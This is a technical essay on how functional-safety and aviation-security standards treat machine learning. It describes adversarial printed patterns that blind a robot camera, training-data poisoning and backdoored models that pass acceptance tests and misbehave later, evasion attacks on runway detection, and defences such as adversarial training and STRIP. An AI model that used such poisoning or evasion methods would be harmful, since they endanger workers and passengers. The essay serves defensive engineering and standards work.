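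The third edition is nearly finished. Voting has closed on Part 1 and on Part 3, which covers software, and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). IEC's 2025 draft of Part 1 uses the technology classes of TR 5469. It applies in full to class I software, which developers can handle with existing methods. It applies to class II software only with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. It offers no route to compliance for class III software, although the hardware that runs such software can still have a SIL. The draft scope of Part 3 mentions classes II and III, but the sentence is too garbled to show whether it includes or excludes them. IEC's list of the main changes to Part 3 does not mention AI.

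The treatment of attackers has changed during the revision. In October 2022 someone who had worked on the revision warned in a mailing-list post, *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, that the draft left out cybersecurity almost completely. The 2025 draft keeps the duty to consider malevolent action in the hazard analysis for all relevant phases of the life cycle, which on a generous reading include the collection of training pictures. It also called it "essential" to take measures against any reasonably foreseeable security risk that an assessment identifies, but IEC's summary of the final version omits that sentence. The third edition will therefore probably require engineers to consider malicious people in general, without naming attacks on learned models or giving methods against them.

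### Usage levels and technology classes in TR 5469

TR 5469 covers AI inside a safety function, AI-controlled equipment that a conventional safety function keeps safe, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Its example of a classification scheme has two axes. The usage level describes how close the AI is to the safety function. The robot cell could contain AI at every level:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example in the robot cell |
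|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can make decisions automatically | The model that decides when the arm must stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, makes no automatic decisions | A model that reports a dirty lens |
| B1 | Development tool for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that works out the stopping distances |
| B2 | Development tool, no automatic decisions by the function | A tool that helps design a warning display |
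| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A model that plans the arm's path and so affects how often it must stop |
| D | No effect on the safety function, because of strict separation | A model that counts finished parts on an isolated computer |

The technology class describes how well engineers can assure the AI. They can develop and review class I technology under existing functional safety standards. These standards are not enough for class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. No such methods are known for class III. A product can contain more than one class. The C++ library that runs a neural network may be class I, while the network itself is more likely to be class II or III.

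At level D, existing standards suffice for every class because the AI cannot affect the safety function. At the other levels, class II technology needs a suitable set of extra requirements, and there is no accepted way to use class III technology. Levels A1 to C also allow only models that finish learning during development.

TR 5469 treats security as one of the factors highly relevant to the classification, but how strict the scheme is about attacks depends on developers, who select the properties that a system must have case by case. If the developer of the robot camera includes resistance to printed patterns, the model may well end up in class III, because researchers have broken many published defences. Without this requirement, the same model can be in class II.

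### Malicious inputs and the mitigations in TR 5469

TR 5469 distinguishes two kinds of malicious input. One kind attacks the software, for example by overflowing a memory buffer, and for this the report refers readers to IEC 62443 and general IT security standards such as ISO/IEC 27001. The other kind makes the model compute a wrong answer while the software runs normally. TR 5469 says that best practice and existing standards for conventional systems are not sufficient against the second kind.

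A note limits TR 5469 to achieving functional safety despite such a threat and excludes how to control the malicious action itself. The report leaves that to security standards, but IEC 62443's definition of an attack hardly covers the printed pattern.

The report nevertheless considers practical attacks "very likely", because adversarial inputs made for one model often work on others, and many products use well-known architectures or pre-trained models that anyone can download. It mentions physical stickers as a proven method. Developers are to assess how an attack would affect safety in the actual installation before they choose countermeasures. The effect depends heavily on the camera and on any processing before the picture reaches the model.

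They should also compare the possible attackers with the possible victims. If these are the same people, TR 5469 accepts that protection may be unnecessary in some cases. An example would be a worker who wears the overalls to avoid constant stops. This is hard to reconcile with machine safety, where designers have long had to account for workers who defeat guards to save time.

Among the countermeasures, adversarial training has the clearest mathematical form. Let θ be the model's parameters, x a training picture, y the correct answer, δ a change to the picture and L the loss, a measure of the model's error. The developer looks for the parameters that solve

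minimise over θ: the average of [ maximum of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

For each picture, the inner step finds the most harmful change of size ε or less. The outer step then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on these altered pictures. Developers usually set ε so that the change is barely visible. A printed pattern, however, changes a small part of the picture beyond recognition, so a model trained this way may still fail against it.

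Other methods are meant to clean the input. MagNet detects manipulated pictures and moves them back towards normal ones, and Defense-GAN uses a generative model for a similar purpose. TR 5469 says both have failed in some scenarios. Developers can also resize pictures at random, compress them, or average the model's answers over many noisy copies. For such input transformations, TR 5469 asks for a test called expectation over transformation, in which the tester optimises the attack across many random transformations at once. This is the closest it comes to specifying evidence, but it sets no pass mark.

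The advice varies in quality. TR 5469 also suggests defensive distillation, which trains a simpler model on the softened outputs of a complex one to make it harder for an attacker to calculate input changes that fool the model. Researchers had already broken this defence in 2016.

Supervision by a separate function is more convincing, because it does not depend on making the model impossible to fool. In the robot cell, a conventional laser scanner could stop the arm whenever anything comes too close. But it is hard to give the supervisor enough information without making the model pointless. A supervisor that checks only the arm's speed and position cannot detect that the model has missed a person, but if a scanner reliably detects everyone, the camera is hardly needed. TR 5469 recognises part of this problem, warning that overly simple limits can make a learned component behave like the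 limiter itself. Adding a second, different model helps less against attacks than against ordinary errors, because the same pattern may fool both.

The report deals with poisoning more briefly. It advises developers to keep records of where data came from, who had access to it and how good it is. It also advises particular care when another company trains the model, because an attacker can design the manipulation so that the model passes the customer's tests and misbehaves only later. As a remedy, it suggests removing neurons that normal data does not activate and then briefly retraining the model on data that the customer has protected.

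None of these measures has a threshold for what is enough. For ordinary errors, TR 5469 describes a statistical evaluation. If the model finds the person in all of 3,000 independent test pictures, its miss rate is below about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. This holds only if the test pictures resemble those the camera will receive in service. An attacker supplies a different kind of picture, so the test can't show how often the model would miss a person wearing the overalls, even with many more ordinary pictures. TR 5469 also warns that resistance to attacks can conflict with functional safety properties, and it leaves that conflict to a higher-level judgement about whether the system is suitable.

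### The TS 22440 series

ISO and IEC are developing TR 5469 into a technical specification, TS 22440. Part 1 contains requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for Part 2, the working group includes experts from the AI committee and the functional safety subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508.

The scopes of Part 2 and Part 3, also published by BSI, include "general considerations on how security threats can affect safety of an AI system". The scope of Part 1, as given in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, covers requirements on properties, risk factors, methods and architectures, but does not mention security. This division suggests that developers will receive advice about attackers rather than obligations, although a scope is only a summary and a requirement on robustness could still cover attacks.

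ISO/IEC registered Parts 1 and 2 of TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, as projects on 6 May 2024. DIN began its national project on Part 1 in February 2025. ISO/IEC closed comments on the committee draft of Part 3 on 11 April 2026. The 2025 draft of the third edition of IEC 61508 depends on TS 22440 for all class II software. If that edition appears before TS 22440 is finished, it will refer developers of such software to an unfinished document.

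### The limits of the security environment

The security environment of TR 63069 is at least workable for the pressure sensors of a chemical vessel, because an attacker has to get into the network or the pipework to falsify a reading, and both have boundaries that someone can protect.

A camera has to let in light from outside. Even if a firewall, an authenticated connection and a locked controller all work as intended, they will deliver an accurate picture of the patterned overalls to the model, and the arm will still hit the person.

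Altering the training data avoids the perimeter in a different way, because the damage happens before the perimeter exists. Suppose the camera's manufacturer pays a contractor to label training pictures, and someone at the contractor labels people in yellow helmets as background. The manufacturer signs the finished model, and the plant checks the signature before installing it. That check confirms only that the plant received what the manufacturer sent, so a model that fails to detect people in yellow helmets would still pass.

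The best argument for relying on the security environment is that it has always included physical access control as well as network protection. Access control keeps strangers away from the robot, and anyone close enough to show the camera a pattern could probably also bridge the contacts of a safety device with a piece of wire. IEC TS 63074 excludes such physical bypasses from its scope, so it would be consistent to exclude the pattern too. This argument is good for a fenced production hall with known staff, but much weaker for a mobile robot in a warehouse that delivery drivers walk through, or for an autonomous machine in a field. A pattern is also less conspicuous than a wire, since a guard who would stop a visitor carrying pliers has no obvious reason to stop one wearing patterned overalls.

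Supply-chain requirements cover part of the poisoning problem. IEC 62443-4-1, on secure product development, requires suppliers to protect their development environment, manage the security risks of components from outside and analyse threats to the product. The supplier has to decide for itself whether this covers data sets, including their pictures and labels, and pre-trained models. If it counts them as components, it must ask who could have altered them, and the contractor in the example would come under scrutiny. Controlling who can change the data still does not ensure that it is sound, because an authorised person may have corrupted it.

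Ladkin recommended listing the assumptions made about the security environment, which would help here. The list could include the assumptions that nobody brings untested patterns into the camera's view and that the manufacturer has rechecked a sample of the contractor's labels. The plant owner could then see that the first assumption is plausible in a locked hall but unrealistic in one open to the public.

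### Corruption and self-evolving components in the EU Machinery Regulation

The firmest obligations for machines sold in the European Union come from a law, the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027 under the timetable set at its adoption. Section 1.1.9 of its Annex III requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data, and the hardware that gives access to them, against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also record evidence of interventions in the software. Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate to the risks, reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that lead to a hazardous situation.

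The duty to withstand malicious attempts fits the printed pattern better than the duty to prevent corruption. The pattern does not change the hardware, software or stored data, but an outsider who uses it to put someone in danger is surely making a malicious attempt. After years of published demonstrations, a manufacturer would also struggle to argue that the method was unforeseeable. But the Regulation does not mention adversarial inputs and gives no test of whether a camera withstands them well enough.

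The EU Machinery Regulation has separate rules for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. An independent body must take part in assessing these components, so the manufacturer cannot declare compliance on its own. Control systems with such behaviour must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, record data on safety-related decisions, and allow people to correct the machine at all times. These rules mainly address systems that develop in an unexpected direction. It is debatable whether they apply to a model that stops learning before delivery, which is the only kind that TR 5469 allows in a safety function.

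The technical report ISO/TR 22100-5, which CEN (2022) adopted in Europe, gives guidance on AI in machinery but excludes safety-related systems that use AI, such as safety sensors.

CENELEC is writing a supporting standard, EN 50742, on protection against corruption. The consultancy IBF Solutions reports that the standard is meant to cover sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 and has reached the final draft. According to KAN's *Combating vulnerabilities with standards*, it should be as compatible as possible with IEC 62443 and suit products from cordless screwdrivers to machine tools. A note in CENELEC's draft excludes the safety of control systems, so the standard may not help much with the duty that best fits the printed pattern.

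According to DIN, its scope covers hardware that can transmit signals or data, and "software and data", if they could influence the safety of the machinery. A trained model stored in the robot's controller clearly falls within this scope. Training data is a harder case, because it could influence safety but normally stays with the manufacturer or a contractor rather than becoming part of the machine. The scope does not mention training data, whereas prEN 18282, CEN's draft standard on cybersecurity for high-risk AI systems, explicitly names manipulation of the training data set.

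## How DO-326A connects aircraft security to DO-178C and the safety assessment

For decades, aircraft makers protected flight controls from attackers by not connecting them to anything an outsider could reach. Blecken, Hintze and God explain in *Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process* why this separation has become impractical. For example, an airline may want to detect wear in a business-class seat motor before it fails. The readings have to leave the aircraft, and an attacker could use the same connection to get in. DO-326A describes a security process for connected aircraft. The process runs alongside the safety assessment, uses its severity classes, and provides requirements to the software developers working under DO-178C.

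### Origins in the Boeing 787

The networks of the Boeing 787 could link passenger services and outside connections with systems needed for safe flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore issued special conditions for the aircraft in 2007 and 2008. A special condition is a rule for one design, which the FAA writes when its general rules do not cover a novel feature. The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), a proposal for a general rule, summarises what such conditions have usually required since then. The manufacturer must isolate the aircraft's systems from unauthorised access or protect them against it, prevent inadvertent and malicious changes to the systems needed for safe flight, and establish procedures that keep the protection working in service.

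These conditions set goals but no method. At first, FAA staff described acceptable methods in issue papers, which track open technical questions during a certification project. RTCA then published a common process, DO-326, in December 2010 and revised it as DO-326A in 2014. Two companion documents followed, DO-356A with methods for carrying out the process and DO-355A on security after the aircraft enters service. EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, publishes the same three standards as ED-202A, ED-203A and ED-204A.

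DO-178C came out in 2011, after the first DO-326, but Torens, in *Safety versus Security in Aviation, Comparing DO-178C with Security Standards*, finds no security guidance in it. The best reason for leaving security out is that the important decisions come before work under DO-178C, which starts once the safety assessment has given each piece of software its DAL. Whether an attacker can reach that software depends on the aircraft's networks, the laptops that mechanics plug in and the companies that supply its data, and a software team sees little of these. Torens concludes that security is not purely a software topic and belongs at the highest level of aircraft development. The omission also has a historical reason, since the DO-178 series dates from 1981, long before the Boeing 787.

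### What counts as an attack

DO-326A deals with "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction", which means deliberate human action that could affect the aircraft by accessing its information or system interfaces without authorisation, or by disrupting or modifying them. The term includes malware. RTCA's *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (2018), the scope text of DO-356A, also mentions forged data.

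The definition excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming. RTCA's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2014) also excludes the security of airports, airlines, and services run by national agencies, such as GPS and air traffic communications. The standard is for transport aircraft with more than 19 passenger seats.

An attack also has to endanger the aircraft to fall under these rules. The FAA gives the example of a device that processes passengers' credit cards. Other rules cover theft of the card numbers, but the device falls under these rules if it also gives attackers a way into systems that affect safety.

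### The process step by step

DO-326A is closer in scope to ARP4754 than to DO-178C. ARP4754 is a guide to developing aircraft and their systems, published by the engineering society SAE. Revision B replaced ARP4754A in December 2023. The companion document, ARP4761A, describes safety assessment methods. Each step of the DO-326A security process has a counterpart in ARP4754, ARP4761A or DO-178C.

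| Security step | Matching activity | What passes between them |
|---|---|---|
| Security plan for certification | Certification plan (ARP4754B), software plan for certification (DO-178C) | Division of work and of evidence |
| Scope and perimeter | Description of functions and architecture (ARP4754B) | Functions, interfaces and data flows go to security |
| Risk assessment | Functional hazard assessment, preliminary safety assessments (ARP4761A) | Severity classes go to security, newly found dangerous effects go to safety |
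| Acceptance decision | Comparison of probability with severity (ARP4761A) | Unacceptable risks go to the system designers |
| Security design | System requirements (ARP4754B), software requirements and design (DO-178C) | Security requirements go to software, derived requirements come back |
| Effectiveness assurance | Verification (ARP4754B, DO-178C) | Test results go to security, vulnerabilities go back to the designers |
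| Evidence to the authority | Final safety assessment (ARP4761A), software accomplishment summary (DO-178C) | Both sets of evidence go to the regulator |

Suppose a manufacturer wants pilots to send the take-off weight from a tablet to the flight management computer over a radio link. The computer uses the weight to work out the take-off speeds. If the weight it receives is much too low, the pilots will try to lift off before the aircraft is fast enough to fly.

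The manufacturer first writes a plan for the security aspects of certification, listing the activities it will carry out and the standards it will follow. How much documentation the regulator expects depends on how severe the effects of an attack could be. According to Torens's summary, DO-326A recommends five of eight planning documents where an attack could have a major effect or worse, and leaves the other three open to negotiation. For minor effects, all eight are negotiable.

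Engineers then define the security scope by listing the equipment that needs protection and every interface through which an attack could reach it. This boundary is called the perimeter. The flight management computer and the radio receiver are inside it. The airline owns the tablet, so the manufacturer might leave it outside and record an assumption, such as that the airline installs only approved software on it. Ministero della Difesa's *Cyber Security for Air Systems* (2020), an Italian military directive that builds on DO-326A, requires engineers to treat the user as a possible part of the attack if the analysis leaves out personnel security. For example, a pilot might unknowingly carry an infected tablet on board.

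The risk assessment starts with threat conditions, which are the effects an attack could have on the aircraft. They are the counterpart of failure conditions, which are the effects of faults. The Italian directive notes that an attack and a fault may have the same effect but different probabilities. The safety engineers have probably already considered what would happen if the computer used a wrong weight and the crew did not notice. If they classed this as hazardous, the second-highest severity, the security engineers can use the same class for a forged weight.

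Some threat conditions have no ready-made severity class. For example, an attacker could falsify both the weight and the display on which the crew would check it. Safety engineers may have set this combination aside because two such faults would almost never occur on the same flight. An attacker can cause both on purpose, so the security team has to ask the safety team how severe the combined effect would be. This is probably the most valuable exchange in the process, because neither team could answer the question alone.

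Next, engineers write threat scenarios. According to Blecken and colleagues, a scenario consists mainly of the origin of the attack, the vulnerabilities, the path, any security measures in the way and the resulting threat condition. An earlier version of DO-356 introduced threat trees, which resemble the fault trees that safety engineers use. Engineers can use a threat tree to find the cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events that lead to the threat condition. For the forged weight, one cut set might be access to the radio link plus a stolen signing key, and another might be the same access plus a programming error in the signature check.

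Engineers do preliminary risk assessments for the aircraft and for each system before detailed design, and repeat both on the finished design. A vulnerability found late can lead to new requirements and another round of assessment.

Deciding whether a risk is acceptable is harder in security than in safety. In safety work, a catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable, which means about once in a billion flight hours. No such figure exists for an attack on an aircraft, just as none exists for an attack on an industrial plant. The FAA expects manufacturers to assess how severe each threat condition is and how likely someone is to exploit the vulnerabilities. Manufacturers have to judge that likelihood from the access, skill and effort an attack would require. If a manufacturer finds the risk unacceptable, it adds security measures and assesses the risk again. The FAA makes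 the final decision on whether this is enough.

In the security design, the measures become requirements, for example that the flight management computer shall reject any weight message without a valid digital signature. Developers trace this requirement to code and test it under DO-178C, like any other software requirement. They develop hardware requirements under the sister standard DO-254.

DO-356A requires some work that DO-178C does not. Blecken and colleagues write that developers must define each security measure's interfaces and assumptions, and consider whether an attacker could bypass the measure or tamper with it. The software team must also tell the security engineers about derived requirements. For example, the team may find that it needs a way to replace signing keys in service, which an attacker could try to use to install a false key.

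Effectiveness assurance then provides the confidence that the measures work. The amount of assurance depends on the SAL.

At the end, the manufacturer submits its evidence with a summary. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a July report from the audit office of the US Congress, describes the American review. FAA engineers examine the aircraft's architecture and risk assessment, approve the test plans and review the results from a prototype with all systems in place. The manufacturer must reduce any risks to the FAA's satisfaction before the FAA certifies the aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) decides how closely to examine each project, and the Aerospace Industries Association's *Civil Aviation Cyber Security Annual Report* (2024) reports that EASA has added cybersecurity to the disciplines it considers in that decision.

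### Security assurance levels and DALs

DO-356A has four security assurance levels. Torens gives the link to severity:

| Worst effect of the attack | Security assurance |
|---|---|
| None | SAL 0 |
| Minor | SAL 1 |
| Major | SAL 2 |
| Hazardous | SAL 3 |
| Catastrophic | Two independent, diverse and isolated measures, one at SAL 3 and one at SAL 2 |

If the manufacturer classed the forged weight as catastrophic, it could combine the signature check with a second measure that compares the received weight with a reading from landing-gear sensors. Diversity means that one programming error or stolen key should not defeat both measures. Isolation means that an attacker who takes over the first cannot switch off the second. This resembles the safety rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

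SALs and DALs both start from severity, but one cannot be derived from the other, as the weight example shows. Suppose a separate unit checks the signatures. If it breaks down when nobody is attacking, it may reject genuine messages, so the pilots type in the weight by hand, or it may let through all messages, which would all be genuine. The safety assessment could reasonably treat either failure as minor and give the software DAL D. If the same unit lets a forged message through, the effect is hazardous, and the check needs SAL 3. A flight control computer may need DAL A but have no SAL, because it contains no security measure.

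The two scales also require different work. DO-356A has 39 assurance objectives, 32 of which apply to individual software and hardware items, though not only to those. Blecken and colleagues divide the objectives into security development objectives and security-specific objectives. The first group covers requirements, design and verification, and developers may be able to meet these objectives through their normal DO-178C work if they also consider attackers. The second group, which includes finding vulnerabilities and trying to defeat the protection, has no counterpart in DO-178C, so a team that has met every objective for DAL A would still have to do this work.

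The Italian directive nevertheless gives an example of equivalence between assurance levels, DALs and the evaluation levels of the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of IT products. This comparison may help a company estimate the effort, but a DAL certificate cannot replace attack tests.

### Refutation testing

In ordinary verification, a tester starts from a requirement and checks that the software meets it. For example, the tester might send the flight management computer a message with an invalid signature and confirm that the computer rejects it. In refutation, the tester starts from the attack scenarios and tries to break the protection as an attacker would.

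For the weight message, a tester could record yesterday's message, which has a valid signature, and resend it today. The tester could also flood the receiver with messages to see whether it skips the signature check under load, or send a malformed message that crashes the program before it checks the signature. The software might pass every test of the written requirement and still accept yesterday's weight, because nobody wrote a requirement about old messages.

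DO-356A includes refutation analysis as well as testing. Engineers doing this analysis examine the hypothesis that a design or implementation has no vulnerabilities. Testers can refute the hypothesis with one successful attack, but they cannot prove it, however many attacks fail. A clean result also depends on the testers' skill and time, but it is still much better evidence that a system can resist an attacker than a requirements-based test, which can only cover what someone thought of in advance.

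Developers who follow DO-178C already test how their software handles abnormal inputs. For security, DO-356A requires them to add inputs that an attacker might choose.

### Legal force in Europe and the United States

EASA made aircraft security a general requirement on 1 July 2020, when it added CS 25.1319 to its certification specifications for large aeroplanes. The wording comes from a committee of American and international experts that the FAA had asked for advice in December 2014. Manufacturers must show that the security risks "have been identified, assessed, and mitigated as necessary" and provide procedures for keeping the protection effective. EASA introduced similar provisions for small aeroplanes, helicopters, engines and propellers.

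AMC 20-42, EASA's acceptable means of compliance for security risk assessment, links CS 25.1319 to DO-326A, which CS 25.1319 does not mention. According to *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published* (Papageorgiou, 2026), AMC 20-42 recognises three standards, DO-326A, DO-356A and DO-355A, along with their European equivalents. This makes them close to compulsory in practice, like DO-178C.

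The United States still relies on special conditions. The FAA issued 68 of them for cybersecurity from 2013 to 2022, and each cost the agency $13,498 on average. It is mainly concerned that conditions written for individual projects may become inconsistent with each other and with other countries' rules. In August 2024 it therefore proposed its own section 25.1319 for large aeroplanes, with parallel rules for engines and propellers. The proposal has the same substance as the European text but is worded differently. Manufacturers would have to identify all threat conditions, assess them and reduce the risks as necessary. The FAA did not propose new rules for small aeroplanes and helicopters because it considers the existing ones sufficient.

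GAO still described the rule as a proposal on 16 July 2026. *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026), from Chemical Facility Security News, reported on 1 June that the FAA had not yet sent a final version to the White House budget office, which reviews rules before publication. In December 2024 the Aerospace Industries Association had expected the final rule before the first quarter of 2026.

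Meanwhile, the FAA continues to issue special conditions, including one in June 2026 for a Honeywell modification to the Boeing 757-200, a design from the early 1980s. Manufacturers lose little from the delay because the FAA already accepts the RTCA standards as a means of meeting special conditions, and a draft advisory circular refers to the same guidance for the new rule. A company that sells in both markets will probably follow DO-326A either way.

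### DO-326B and ER-042

RTCA and EUROCAE published a B revision in autumn 2024. The Aerospace Industries Association dates it to September, and *New Publication* (Goebel, 2024) dates the European version, ED-202B, to 17 October.

The revision deals mainly with changes to existing aircraft. EUROCAE (2024) explained when it announced the draft that manufacturers needed help classifying changes as minor or major, and deciding what to do when a change brings a security threat to a product whose certification never covered security. It also wanted to make security updates on certified products easier and to close gaps between ED-202A and ED-203A. The final version, EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024), improves the discussion of the security process in section 3.5 and of change impact in section 4, and adds a questionnaire on the impact of a change. None of the changes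 EUROCAE lists concerns machine learning, for which another committee is preparing ED-324/ARP6983.

Suppose the manufacturer replaces the radio receiver in the weight example with a newer model that can also connect to the internet. The pilots would notice no difference, but the computer would have a new connection to the outside world. An impact analysis should identify this connection before anyone treats the replacement as routine.

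ED-202B supersedes ED-202A, but aircraft programmes still cite the older revision. The most obvious reason is that AMC 20-42 recognises the A revisions, so a manufacturer who follows them is using a method EASA has already accepted. Programmes also run for years, and changing standards midway would mean renegotiating plans with the regulator. The process has changed little between revisions, so there is little reason to hurry.

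DO-356A has no B revision yet, and many companies evidently found it hard to interpret. EUROCAE's *New Publication* (2026) announced a 28 July supplement, ER-042, identical to RTCA's RR-003. It answers frequent questions about using ED-202B and ED-203A in aircraft programmes and includes discussion papers on the more complex topics. A manufacturer can thus combine the B revision of the process with the A revision of the methods. ER-042 clarifies existing guidance without replacing either standard.

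### Security after delivery

Security arguments become outdated quickly, so DO-355A covers the aircraft's life after certification. According to Torens, the original DO-355 covers airborne software, components, ground equipment and training, and separates the responsibilities of the company that holds the design approval from those of the operator. The assumption about the airline's tablet becomes an instruction to the airline to control the software its staff install.

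American operators must maintain an aircraft network security program if the special conditions for their aircraft depend on operator action. The program describes how the operator controls access to the aircraft's networks, recognises incidents and recovers from them. FAA staff monitor it as part of normal oversight.

Regulators can also treat a security weakness as a safety defect. National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026) reports a directive of 17 February 2026 that requires locks on certain network interfaces to prevent unauthorised access. Canada's regulator had issued its own directive in January 2025. Regulators normally use airworthiness directives for defects such as a cracked part or a faulty valve, so airlines already know the procedure.

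Part-IS extends the European rules from aircraft to organisations, which must manage information security risks that could affect aviation safety. It has applied to design and production organisations since October 2025, and to airlines, maintenance companies and air traffic services, among others, since February 2026. If the weight data comes from an office computer at the airline, DO-326A covers the aircraft system that receives the data, and Part-IS requires the airline to protect the computer.

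A company certified under ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security, can build on that work to comply with Part-IS. According to the Aerospace Industries Association, EASA has been preparing guidance on how to do this. RTCA and EUROCAE have also been drafting a report on information security management for aviation organisations. Aircraft products certified under EASA's rules are exempt from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

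### Objections to the process

Torens objects to the volume of material. DO-326A and DO-356A together have almost 500 pages and more than 90 objectives, while DO-178C has 144 pages and 71 objectives. The scales also differ, with five DALs and four SALs. DO-178C adjusts the work for each objective, whereas DO-326A adjusts it for whole plans. However, much of the work overlaps. DO-356A identifies the security-specific objectives and explains how a company can extend its existing development process to meet the others. This should reduce the work for a company with a good software process, although its staff would still have to read the additional material.

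ARP4754A and DO-178C specify what system engineers must give software engineers, including requirements, DALs and a description of the system. Blecken and colleagues' more serious criticism is that there is no comparably detailed account of the information flow for security. Appendix A of DO-326A does describe how the security activities depend on safety assessment and system development, so the gap is mainly between the security experts who assess the whole system and the programmers who write its software. In the weight example, a programmer who receives only the requirement to check signatures may never learn that the security team was worried about old messages. Blecken and colleagues propose that system engineers always pass on the security requirements and SALs, and that they may also pass on the threat scenarios. Making the scenarios optional looks too weak, because testers need them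 for refutation.

Aviation documents also differ on whether to separate or merge the safety and security analyses. DO-326A keeps the two processes parallel. The Italian directive uses DO-326A's concepts but adds threat conditions to the safety analysis, so that faults and attacks appear in the same tables and trees. This makes it easier to notice that an attack is most dangerous when some other equipment has already failed. However, safety tables usually need a probability for each event, and according to the directive, estimating one for an attack is not entirely correct mathematically. When the potential attackers are unknown, the directive tells engineers to assume that the unwanted event has happened and work backwards through the possible attack paths, weighing each by factors such as known vulnerabilities, the exposure of the entry point and the effort required. The parallel process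 is easier to defend to a regulator, provided that the safety and security teams exchange their results.

The dispute about electric air taxis concerns how much security smaller aircraft need. EASA's framework for these aircraft follows its security rules for large aeroplanes. A EUROCAE group has been drafting ED-305, which would adapt ED-202 and ED-203 to the risk profile of air taxis. Members of the group responsible for the original standards raised concerns about how the draft adjusts the objectives for each SAL. A lower standard for an aircraft with four passengers seems reasonable only if one considers a single accident, because the same vulnerability could affect a whole fleet at once. Torens warns that automated aircraft could operate in very large numbers, which would make very large incidents possible.

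It is difficult to tell how well any of this works in service. GAO knows of no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics. That is encouraging, but it could be because the protection works, because few have tried or because attacks went unreported. GAO also found that the FAA's special conditions, together with the proposed rule, align with all the key practices it had identified for reducing cybersecurity risk. This agreement is not surprising, because GAO drew the practices partly from documents by RTCA, which publishes DO-326A. In its audit, GAO compared procedures and did not try to hack into an aircraft.

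The exclusions in DO-326A leave a more definite gap. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a separate report from September, found that attackers could intercept or spoof the text messages that pilots and controllers exchange, because of limits in authentication, encryption and protocol design. For example, an attacker could send a false cancellation of a flight's clearance. A manufacturer cannot fix a national communication service, so it makes practical sense to leave the service's security to the agencies that run it. But the aircraft still has to act on the messages, and a false one may arrive while every system on board is working as designed and certified.

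## What aviation guidance says about attacks on machine learning

The Aerospace Industries Association's cybersecurity subcommittee wrote in *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (February 2024) that the industry's standards DO-178C, DO-326A and DO-356A may help to secure the software that runs a learned model but cannot fully protect the aircraft. The subcommittee's chair came from GE Aerospace and its vice-chair from Boeing, companies that may have to certify such models.

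Existing processes largely deal with the weaknesses that learned models share with other software, such as a bug in code that reads external data. The subcommittee was more worried about the data set and the computers used for training, because someone who tampers with either can change what the model learns without access to the aircraft. It found that current guidance gives no protection against data poisoning. The guidance also doesn't deal with attackers who extract a model to study it, or who create conditions in which the system never uses the model. The subcommittee's list omits evasion in the usual sense, where the model runs but an altered input makes it give a wrong answer.

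The SAE G-34 and EUROCAE WG-114 committees were already drafting a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, but considered only unintentional errors. The subcommittee wanted the standard's first issue to cover protection against attacks. Without it, manufacturers might be unable to show that a learned model is secure, and regulators could not certify it. The gap was larger for ground software, because DO-278A, the air traffic counterpart of DO-178C, had no companion security standard.

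The complaint about "current guidance" was slightly too broad, because the subcommittee's reference list includes a draft in which EASA, the European regulator, was extending its own guidance on machine learning. The complaint is best read as a criticism of the certification standards, and it was right about them.

### The status of EASA's Concept Paper

EASA published the final version of that draft, Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning, in March 2024. It covers Level 1 systems, which assist a human, and Level 2 systems, which can act on their own under human oversight. It contains objectives for applicants and "anticipated" means of compliance, which are early suggestions about how to meet those objectives.

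The Concept Paper is not binding, and EASA describes it as not yet definitive guidance. EASA may still apply it to a particular project by referring to it in a certification review item, a document that settles an open question with one applicant, or by using it to write special conditions for the first aircraft with learned models. EASA expects existing rules, including CS 25.1319 on aircraft security, to remain valid for these models once the missing means of compliance are written.

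### Evasion, poisoning and "oracle" attacks

One of EASA's worked examples is a visual landing guidance system. In a simple version, a camera in the nose of the aircraft photographs the ground ahead, and a machine learning model finds the runway and shows the pilots how far they are from its centreline.

Under objective IS-01, the manufacturer should identify the information security risks to the system and its data sets that could affect safety, including threats that arise only because the system uses machine learning. EASA suggests considering three types of attack: evasion, poisoning and "oracle" attacks. In an evasion attack on the landing system, an attacker might lay coloured sheets in a field in a pattern that makes the model see the runway too far to the left. In a poisoning attack, an attacker might mislabel the runway in some of the training pictures. "Oracle" attack is EASA's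 name for model probing, and EASA warns companies not to treat it only as theft of intellectual property.

Under objective IS-02, the manufacturer should document how it will reduce these risks. For methods, EASA points to a list of security controls specific to machine learning in a 2021 report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Under IS-03, the manufacturer should then verify that its controls reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

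For poisoning, EASA gives the example of a technique called STRIP. A tester blends one picture with many unrelated pictures and runs the model on each blend. The answers for a clean picture vary a good deal, but a picture with a hidden trigger keeps producing the answer that the attacker chose. The tester can measure the variation as entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives answer i, and the tester averages H over all the blends. An unusually low average suggests a trigger. But STRIP is useful only if the tester has a picture that contains the trigger, and before the system enters service, the only such pictures may be the poisoned ones in the training data. STRIP was also designed for models that choose between classes, so a model that outputs a distance from the centreline would need a different measure.

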